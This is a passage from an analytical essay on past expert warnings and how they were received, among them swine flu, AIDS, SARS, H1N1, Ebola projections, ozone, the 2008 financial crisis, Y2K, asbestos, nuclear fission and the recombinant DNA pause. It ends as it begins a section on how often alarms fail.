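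Sencer's memo recommended making enough vaccine for all 213 million Americans and giving it to them within three months. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within two weeks to secure a supply of them, but they did not need to know whether anyone would use the vaccine. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, asked at what point the government should stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because vaccination takes two weeks to give immunity, whereas flu makes people ill within days and can cross the country by air. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested finding out whether the military could vaccinate everyone fast enough for a stockpile to work, but nobody followed this up.

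President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and occasionally death. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

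This was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the epidemic never came and vaccination cannot explain why. Vaccination started more than six months after the Fort Dix outbreak had died out and reached fewer than one American in five. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the specialists for placing too much confidence in theories based on little evidence, and the government for deciding more than it had to in March. Ordering the vaccine was reasonable even at the low odds of an epidemic that most of the committee had in mind, but committing to vaccinate everyone without saying what evidence would change the plan was much harder to justify.

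### AIDS, from 1981

On 5 June 1981 the CDC's weekly bulletin described five young gay men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia that normally affects only people with badly weakened immune systems. A month later it reported 26 gay men in New York and California with Kaposi's sarcoma, a similarly rare cancer. By the end of 1982 the CDC had found the same immune failure in people with haemophilia, who depended on clotting products made from the blood of thousands of donors, and in an infant who had received a transfusion. This pattern strongly suggested an infection that blood could carry, although nobody had yet identified a virus.

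In January 1983 CDC epidemiologists were confident enough to meet representatives of the blood industry and urge them to screen donors. Many blood bankers replied that a handful of AIDS cases did not justify the cost, or the stigma for gay donors. In March the government asked people at high risk not to give blood. A test for HIV became available only in March 1985, by which time about half of the roughly 16,000 Americans with haemophilia had caught the virus.

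The wider response was slow too. President Ronald Reagan gave his first major speech on AIDS in May 1987, after more than 20,000 Americans had died. Prejudice was one reason, since the disease had first appeared among gay men and people who injected drugs. Another was that infected people usually stayed well for years, so the number of patients reflected how far the virus had spread years earlier.

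Once specialists had several years of data, they forecast the American AIDS epidemic fairly well. In 1986 the US Public Health Service projected 270,000 cases and 179,000 deaths by the end of 1991. By then doctors had reported about 206,000 cases and 133,000 deaths. Those totals missed some cases, so the projection was too high by about a third at most. AIDS has since killed more than 40 million people worldwide. The early warning was correct, and people could see that blood banks should screen their donors without forecasting a toll that large.

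### SARS, 2003

In November 2002, people in Guangdong province in southern China began to fall ill with an unexplained pneumonia. Provincial investigators described it in a report in January, but officials treated the report as secret and most hospitals never saw it. On 11 February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad, China told the WHO of 305 cases and five deaths and said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later, a doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

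Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, examined one of these travellers and alerted colleagues at the end of February. He caught the disease and died a month later. On 12 March the WHO issued a global alert, although it did not yet know what caused the illness. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing were treating far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official case count from 37 to 339.

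Health workers then traced contacts, isolated patients and quarantined people who might have caught the virus. In July 2003, after about 8,100 cases, the WHO announced that they had broken the chain of transmission. The threat was real despite the small total, because SARS had already spread between people in several countries and killed about one in ten of those known to have it. Containment probably worked because patients were most infectious some days after they became ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. The virus that causes COVID-19 often spreads before symptoms appear, which makes the same measures much less effective.

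### H1N1, 2009

In April 2009, American laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in two children in California, while doctors in Mexico were reporting severe pneumonia in young adults. The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June. It was confident that the virus would spread, but much less sure how many people it would kill. When declaring the pandemic, the director-general, Margaret Chan, said the WHO expected it to be of moderate severity, at least at first.

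Many governments prepared for a worse pandemic than the 2009 swine flu turned out to be. British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country recorded 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Laboratories worldwide confirmed about 18,500 deaths, though later estimates that allow for untested patients range from roughly 150,000 to 575,000.

Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, and Neil Rau, an infectious disease specialist, instead blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to Inside Story. They objected that the WHO's definition of a pandemic no longer required the virus to be completely new or to cause widespread, severe disease. H1N1 met only this looser definition. An outside committee chaired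 by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the study of 1976, reviewed the WHO's conduct. It found no evidence of commercial influence but criticised the WHO for failing to explain severity clearly.

The WHO was right about the spread and, in June, about the likely severity. But it used the word "pandemic", which most people associated with mass death, and governments' plans assumed a deadlier virus.

### Ebola, 2014

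Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, had helped to control Ebola outbreaks in nine countries. MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015) recounts how the charity's Geneva office heard of a "mysterious disease" in Guinea on 14 March 2014. An MSF epidemiologist, Michel Van Herp, noticed the patients' hiccups, a typical sign of Ebola, and laboratory tests confirmed the diagnosis a week later. Past outbreaks had mostly stayed in remote villages, but this one had begun where three countries meet, and a case soon appeared in Guinea's capital, 650 km away.

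On 31 March MSF publicly called the outbreak "unprecedented" because the cases were so widely scattered. The next day the WHO's chief spokesperson objected that it was similar to earlier outbreaks. Van Herp later recalled that he had no doubt.

The WHO's view looked reasonable for a while, as cases fell in Guinea in May and MSF moved its team out of Liberia after 21 days without a new case there. But the virus was spreading unnoticed in Sierra Leone, and from there it set off new outbreaks in Guinea and Liberia. On 21 June MSF declared the epidemic "out of control", with transmission in more than 60 places, and said that it could not cope alone. Its director of operations compared the appeal to "shouting into a desert". Guinea's president had already accused the charity of spreading panic to raise money, and in June Sierra Leone's government told the WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed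 deaths.

The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August, 130 days after MSF's first warning and 48 days after its second. By then nearly 1,000 people had died.

Other evidence supports MSF's account of the delay, although MSF had its own reputation to defend. An Associated Press investigation of internal WHO messages, carried by CBS News as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, found that staff had raised the possibility of an emergency two months before the WHO declared one. The WHO resisted partly for fear of angering the affected countries, harming their economies or disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. CTV News reports that a memo to Chan on 10 June warned that a declaration could be seen as a "hostile act". A WHO spokeswoman said that the documents had been misinterpreted and that politics had played no role. But in 2015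 an expert panel blamed "a hope that the crisis could be managed by good diplomacy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

The West African Ebola epidemic ended in 2016. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives the final totals as 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths.

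### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014 the CDC published a much larger number. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody increased the response and people did not change their behaviour. They suspected that the true number of infections was 2.5 times the reported number, because experts' estimates of the hospital beds in use were well above what their model predicted from reported cases. Correcting for this raised the total to 1.4 million.

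The model divided patients into three groups. With no effective isolation, a patient infected an average of 0.3 people a day. The figure was 0.03 for patients isolated at home or in the community, and 0.02 for those in treatment units. Patients remained infectious for six days. If u, h and e are the shares of patients in these three groups, the average number of people each patient infects is approximately

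R = 6 × (0.3u + 0.03h + 0.02e)

In the model's scenario for Liberia, 82% of patients in late August were not effectively isolated, 8% were isolated in the community and 10% were in treatment units. This made R about 1.5, so the epidemic was growing. If 45% were isolated in the community and 25% were in treatment units, R would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would shrink. Meltzer and colleagues therefore emphasised both the threat and the target of isolating about 70% of patients, which would end the epidemic. They calculated that each month's delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak.

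Comparing 1.4 million with the final count of under 30,000 is misleading for two reasons. Only the larger number includes an allowance for unreported infections, so the fair comparison is with the projection without it, 550,000. More importantly, the projection described what would happen without further action, and a great deal of further action followed, so the final count cannot by itself show that the projection was wrong. Meltzer and colleagues had written that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out their plans.

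Other evidence suggests that it was still too high. The table compares the projections, without the correction for unreported cases, with the cases the two countries reported. The figures come from Meltzer and colleagues, Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), and CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

| Country and date in 2014 | Projected cases without further action | Reported cases |
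|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Liberia, 31 October | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model's forecasts were accurate to within 10% two weeks ahead. Four months ahead, they were too high by a factor of 28 for Liberia and too low for Sierra Leone, even though Sierra Leone had received extra help.

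Washington and Meltzer used the same model to estimate how many cases treatment and isolation prevented in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* gives the total as 9,097. Adding these to the reported cases makes about 15,600, well short of 23,000. Some of the gap may reflect changes before 23 September, but Chowell and colleagues offer a further explanation. Ebola passes mainly between people in close contact, and more than 70% of infections can occur within families. Local outbreaks therefore tended to slow after a few rounds of infection, sometimes before any large intervention. National totals had seemed to grow exponentially partly because these outbreaks started at different times.

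Most other modellers made similar errors. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response, 18 of which were too high. Errors grew with each week further into the future, but were about 90% smaller when the model included something to slow the epidemic's growth.

A later review by Subramanian, Nadella and Swaminathan compared forecasts with the number of deaths. Recchia and colleagues report that only 37% of the forecasts fell between 50% and 150% of the actual toll, or between roughly 5,700 and 17,000 deaths. Four of seven "best case" forecasts were also too high. Only three of the studies had predicted deaths directly. For the rest, the reviewers multiplied forecast cases by a fatality rate, which may have added some error. Even so, the record is poor, and most of the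 errors were overestimates, unlike the underestimates that specialists made about COVID-19 in early 2020.

The projection may have helped to prevent what it described. Chowell and colleagues think the dire forecasts were probably the catalyst for a strong international response. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the model, and that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. However, the CDC was judging its own work, and the dates limit how much of the decline in cases the projection can explain. Liberia's weekly cases peaked in mid-September, before the CDC published the projection on 26 September. In Lofa County, one of the worst-hit areas, cases were already falling by the end of August. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of that decline to the expansion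 of a treatment centre from 10 beds to 100.

Earlier warnings and Liberia's own efforts therefore deserve more of the credit for reversing the epidemic there. The projection may have helped more in Sierra Leone, where weekly cases did not peak until mid-November.

In 2014, Zeynep Tufekci, who later urged people to prepare for COVID-19, repeated the CDC's figure of a million Ebola cases. Slate Star Codex denies that this was a failed prediction, because she was arguing that the epidemic might become enormous and that governments should prepare in case it did. That is a fair defence of her warning, but it does not justify the figure of a million cases.

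### How each epidemic influenced the next response

SARS had the clearest effect on later policy. In 2005 the WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations, largely because China had concealed its outbreak. The new rules required countries to report potential international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them and allowed the WHO to use unofficial reports. They also created the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the WHO first declared for H1N1. Several Asian governments made preparations after SARS that they later adapted for COVID-19, and these are equally well documented.

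The swine flu programme affected policy within weeks of its suspension. Manufacturers had combined some of the swine flu vaccine with the only available vaccine against Victoria flu, an ordinary strain, so the government was withholding both. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the combined vaccine despite the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. He released it, then commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study because he had found it hard even to know what questions to ask.

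American officials had 1976 in mind in 2009. Fineberg wrote a note for a new electronic edition of the study that April, as H1N1 appeared. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described the president and his advisers as caught, as in 1976, between neglecting their duty and giving people unnecessary treatment. In May the government ordered bulk vaccine but put off deciding whether to use it, the approach Alexander had wanted in 1976. The earlier failure probably influenced this choice, though the resemblance alone does not prove it.

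Claims about other effects of 1976 are more speculative. Sencer lost his job at the CDC in 1977 and later ran New York City's health department in the first years of AIDS, when activists accused him of doing too little. The swine flu programme may have made him cautious, but New York's slow response had other plausible causes, including prejudice and a shortage of money.

The reasons quoted from the WHO's 2014 messages for hesitating to declare an emergency over Ebola concern the affected countries, their economies and the pilgrimage. Many people suspect that the WHO was also reluctant because it had been accused of exaggerating H1N1 in 2009. The timing makes this plausible, but it remains a guess.

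Ebola led to new institutions, including a WHO emergencies programme and the vaccine fund that moved quickly in January 2020, but it did not make emergency declarations much faster. After Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, the WHO's expert committee declined three times to recommend declaring a PHEIC. The WHO declared one in July 2019, nearly a year after the outbreak began.

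## What happened to warnings about ozone, banks, computers and new technologies?

Governments had only weeks to act on most warnings of epidemics. Chemists gave them more than a decade's notice of serious damage to the ozone layer, and a British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos a century before the UK banned it. Extra time did not guarantee an earlier response. The extra time helped more when a remedy existed and the people who had to pay for it could afford it.

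### Ozone

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they are stable and do not burn. Molina and Rowland reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

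Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFC-12, one of the most common of these gases, lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making it.

Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray. Consumers organised boycotts, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out most CFC spray cans. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. But most countries did nothing, and growth in other uses cancelled out the reduction.

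The industry fought back. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a full-page 1975 advertisement in which the chemical company DuPont argued that "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." Rowland spent more than a decade arguing for a ban to Congress, state legislatures and reporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* describes how he suffered personally for opposing a $28-billion-a-year industry.

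DuPont had an obvious interest in delay, but the science was also uncertain. Nobody had detected any ozone loss from CFCs, and scientists expected noticeable losses only in the middle of the twenty-first century. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. The chemists had been right about the danger, but it arrived decades earlier than they expected. According to OpenMind, Susan Solomon, a US government scientist, explained the hole a year later. Clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter help to release chlorine, which destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

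In September 1987 about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required countries to phase them out, and the treaty has now eliminated almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

The measurements made the negotiations more urgent, but governments signed before researchers had firmly established that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole. DuPont's president was still resisting deeper cuts in early 1988. The company announced that March that it would stop making CFCs, after an international review found ozone losses over populated northern regions also.

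It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and that developing countries accounted for less than 5% of use in the 1970s. This left negotiators with relatively few interests to satisfy, and the largest producers could expect to sell the replacements.

Substitutes for CFC spray cans already existed in 1974, but many other substitutes appeared only once companies expected regulation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, and in 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. In January 1988 AT&T announced a cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC solvent within a year. Existing substitutes therefore helped bring about the treaty, which also brought new ones onto the market.

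Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975. The ozone hole would still have formed, because so much of the gas was already in the air or in equipment. But chlorine over the poles would have peaked about 30% lower, and the hole would have closed about 25 years sooner. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers assumed that companies could have adopted in the 1970s some techniques that they announced only in the late 1980s.

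The delay therefore did harm, but far less than ignoring the warning would have done. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would prevent about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States alone. Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990) attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

### The 2008 financial crisis

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to celebrate Alan Greenspan's eighteen years as head of the US Federal Reserve. Most of them believed that new financial products had made the system safer by spreading risk among many investors. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in a speech to the meeting that these products might have made the system more dangerous (Rajan 2005, *The Greenspan Era*).

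He argued that investment managers' pay encouraged them to take "tail risks", which bring a steady income in most years and an occasional huge loss. Managers earned much more when their returns were high but lost relatively little when returns were poor. Suppose a manager insures $100 million of debt for a premium of $1 million a year, and the debt has a 2% chance each year of becoming worthless. The insurance loses an average of $1 million a year, but the manager has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without paying a claim and appearing highly skilled.

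Managers also had a reason to copy one another, because they were unlikely to be fired for a mistake that everyone else had made. Low interest rates pushed them to take more risk to get higher returns. Banks could sell ordinary loans to other investors, but they tended to keep the most complicated risks and depended on being able to trade to limit their losses. If everyone tried to sell at once, the banks might be unable to steady the market as they had in the past.

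Rajan said these changes might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He proposed closer supervision of institutions such as hedge funds and suggested that managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay invested in the assets they managed until a year after they left.

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same day. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) pointed out that output and inflation had become steadier over the previous twenty years, and that the financial system had come through the 2001–03 falls in share prices without cutting off credit. He expected employers and sophisticated clients to restrain reckless managers out of self-interest, and doubted that regulating pay would work. Leonard (2009), in *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun*, recounts that Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary,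 called Rajan "misguided" and that critics treated him as a "Luddite".

Kohn's evidence was sound, but it came mostly from falls in share prices. Rajan had already warned in his speech that a credit shock might do more damage. A pension fund whose shares lose a quarter of their value can wait for them to recover, but a bank that borrows for a few days at a time can fail as soon as its lenders refuse to renew the loans, and the firms it owes money to may then fail too. This happened in 2007 and 2008, after US house prices fell and investors could not tell which institutions held the bad mortgages.

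Rajan got the mechanism of the crisis largely right but did not predict when it would come. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), he said he had never expected one so severe. He attributed the hostile reception of his warning partly to the occasion, but more to a belief that the Federal Reserve could always repair the damage.

He explained further in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020). Over coffee after the speech, two senior central bankers told him that private firms could look after themselves. Two people from private finance said that the central bankers had to stop the firms, because competition kept any one of them from holding back alone. A year or more later, he asked a group of risk managers whether they were worried. One told him privately that anyone who had been worried no longer worked there.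 These are one participant's recollections from fifteen years later, but they fit the incentives he described in 2005.

Other economists made bolder forecasts. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, searched for people who had predicted that a fall in house prices would cause a recession. To qualify, they had to have made the prediction themselves in public, explained their reasoning, linked housing to the wider economy, and given some indication of timing. Bezemer found twelve, including the economists Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Wynne Godley.

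Most of them paid close attention to debt. Godley's models tracked what households, firms and governments owed one another. A household that earns $100 and borrows $10 can spend $110. If it borrows only $5 the next year, its spending falls to $105, even though its debt is still rising. An economy that relies on growing household debt can therefore slide into recession as soon as borrowing slows. Many central banks used models that left out these balance sheets and did not show this risk.

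The twelve explained the danger much better than they predicted its timing. Kurt Richebächer, a former bank economist, warned in September 2001 that the US housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", but house prices kept rising for almost five years. In 2003 Jakob Madsen forecast Denmark's worst recession since the Second World War, about four years before the country's housing boom ended. Fred Harrison, a British writer, was much closer. He predicted in 2005 that the UK property market would turn in late 2007 or early 2008, and prices began to fall in November 2007. Godley foresaw the slowdown in 2007 but expected US growth to fall only to around zero, and the economy shrank.

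One of the twelve, Stephen Keen, wrongly predicted in 2006 that Australia's debts would cause a recession. Official forecasts seemed to support him when Bezemer wrote in mid-2009, but Australia's economy contracted for only one quarter before growing again.

Bezemer knew that a search for people who had predicted the crash could pick up lucky guesses, and argued that luck was less likely because the forecasters shared a theory. The shared theory does make their predictions more credible, but Bezemer did not count similar predictions that failed, so the theory's reliability remains unknown. The twelve forecasters do disprove the claim, common among officials after the crash, that nobody had seen it coming. But a regulator listening to them in 2003 would have had no good way of knowing whether the crash was one year away or five.

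### The year 2000 computer problem

Everyone knew in advance when the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, would arise. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Programmers had noticed the flaw decades earlier, and public warnings increased after 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager described it in the magazine *Computerworld*.

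Organisations searched their software for dates, corrected or replaced the faulty programs, and tested them with the clock set forward. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it at nearly £400 billion, then worth more than $600 billion. Some of that money bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

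Very little went wrong, but there were enough failures to prove that the fault was real. A US spy satellite system stopped processing images for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them incorrect assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Members of the US Congress defended the spending on Y2K. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, argued that the government's $8 billion must have been well spent, because private companies had also spent heavily and their boards would not have permitted waste. This is weak evidence, because directors feared lawsuits, took advice from consultants who sold repairs, and were unlikely to be blamed if they spent as much as everyone else.

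Countries that spent little are a better test. In September 1999 a US Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. None of the three had serious disruption at the new year. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* calls this "somewhat surprising". Lee, a student writing in Harvard's newspaper, cited Italy as proof that Americans had been gullible.

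Defenders of the repairs reply that Russia and many poorer countries relied less on computers and had more practice at coping with breakdowns, as The CFO notes. They add that countries that started late could use corrected software that American and other suppliers had already paid to develop. Some failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Robert Bennett, the Senate committee's chairman, as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention their problems.

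These replies explain part of the difference, but Italy was a rich country with modern banks, telephones and power stations. If unrepaired computers had been likely to paralyse a society, Italy should have had at least some obvious trouble, so the predictions of general collapse were probably false alarms. The narrower warning that banks, pension funds and governments had to correct their central records was sound, because the mechanism was certain and tests exposed the errors before the date arrived.

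No one yet knows how much of the money was necessary. Slate found that the Senate committee had avoided the question and that no government, company or university had investigated it since. It would have been cheaper to repair only the systems whose failure could do serious harm and fix the rest when they broke.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers' lungs and that the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass, under a microscope. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, is a history of what followed.

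In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from one workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about this in 1906, but added that dust control had reportedly improved, so the disease was less likely in future. The inquiry did not check what had happened to the other nine. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among female textile workers. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

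The first proper health survey of asbestos workers, in 1930, found lung scarring in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the industry and in none with less than four. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Deane had warned of lung damage but not of cancer, which proved much deadlier. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste heaps as children. Britain and the European Union did not ban all asbestos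 until 1998–99.

Part of the delay arose because asbestos takes 10 to 40 years to make people ill. The patients doctors saw had breathed the dust decades earlier, so factory owners could always reply that conditions had improved since, and nobody could disprove it for another generation. Visitors to the factories also met healthy old workers, but not the ones who had died. Deane had pointed out the error of judging by the survivors in 1898 and asked for statistics comparing death rates.

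Money explains much of the rest. Companies kept the profits from asbestos, while workers, families, health services and insurers paid for the illness it caused. Some US oil refineries were using mineral wool instead in the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. But asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the harm, and producers' cartels worked to keep alternatives off the market.

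Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns against pollution, but a large difference is plausible because asbestos diseases appear long after exposure. Across the European Union, asbestos was expected to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people over 35 years.

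The Agency had set out to study harms that governments had neglected, but its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), also re-examined about 80 alleged false alarms.

### Makers who warned about their own technology

Some AI researchers are now warning about their own work, as nuclear physicists did in 1939 and geneticists did in 1974. Rowland and Deane, by contrast, warned about other people's products, CFCs and asbestos respectively.

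Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When an atom splits, it may release neutrons that split other atoms. If each split causes two more, 80 rounds take about a millionth of a second and produce about 2⁸⁰ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and Szilard, who was by then in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb.

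Leo Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements of how many neutrons uranium released. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, thought the danger remote but reluctantly agreed to wait. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results in March and April 1939. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

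Szilard then tried to keep the United States from falling behind. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The letter warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, pointed to German interest in uranium, and urged the government to support American research. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee, whose first grant was only $6,000.

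Even after the letter, American work remained slow until 1941, when British scientists reported that a few kilograms of one form of uranium would be enough for a bomb. But the early money supported Fermi and Szilard's research on reactors, which led to the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942 and to the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The letter was meant to protect the world from a German bomb, but it helped to speed up an American one. Germany, meanwhile, had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached the president.

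Secrecy worked better once physicists had a common enemy. From 1940 American scientists voluntarily withheld papers on fission, including a measurement showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. They might have noticed their mistake if the paper had been published, although their programme had many other problems.

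Geneticists had more success. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into bacteria, and some worried about creating bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. Berg's group had no evidence of harm but could describe a plausible way it might occur.

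As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Researchers could resume most experiments if they used precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

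The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978 as evidence accumulated. In one set of tests, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval. No one has traced an epidemic to this research. The original fears were probably exaggerated, and some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. But the pause delayed a limited set of experiments for about seven months, which was a small sacrifice when nobody knew the risk.

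Several things helped Berg's group succeed where Szilard had failed. The group asked for a short pause in particular experiments, while Szilard had asked for indefinite silence about a whole discovery. Relatively few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public grants. Above all, none of the scientists believed that an enemy would use the pause to build a weapon first.

The table compares these cases, chosen for their different outcomes. Lead time is the time from the warning to the harm. Where the harm never came or had already begun, it is the time from the warning to the main response.

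| Case | Lead time | Was the mechanism known? | Was a remedy available? | Who bore the cost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 11 years to the discovery of the hole | Yes, except for the polar chemistry | Yes for spray cans, partly for other uses | Producers and users of CFCs, with little effect on most consumers | Late but successful action |
| 2008 crisis | About 2 years from Rajan's speech, up to 6 from other warnings | Largely | Yes, but disputed and untested | Taxpayers, borrowers and people who lost their jobs | Little preventive action, then a severe crisis |
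| Year 2000 problem | About 6 years from the first prominent public warnings | Yes | Yes | Organisations that repaired their systems | Few failures, with an unknown share of the money wasted |
| Asbestos | 33 years to the first rules, about 100 to a ban | Lung damage from the start, cancers only later | Dust control early, substitutes for most uses by the 1970s | Workers, families, health services and insurers | Hundreds of thousands of deaths |
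| Nuclear fission | 6 years to the first use of the bomb | In outline | No, since secrecy needed everyone's agreement | Japanese civilians, and US taxpayers who funded the bomb | The warning sped up the weapon |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months from the letter to Asilomar | Only as a possibility | Yes, a pause followed by containment | Researchers whose experiments had to wait | The pause held, and the rules were later relaxed |

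## When is a warning that may be wrong worth acting on?

Nobody knows what share of expert warnings are false alarms. Researchers have counted particular kinds of warning, but their results depend heavily on which cases they include and what they treat as a failure. A government can still decide sensibly without this figure by working out how likely a harm must be for early action to be worthwhile, then judging whether, given the warning, the harm is at least that likely.

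### How often alarms fail

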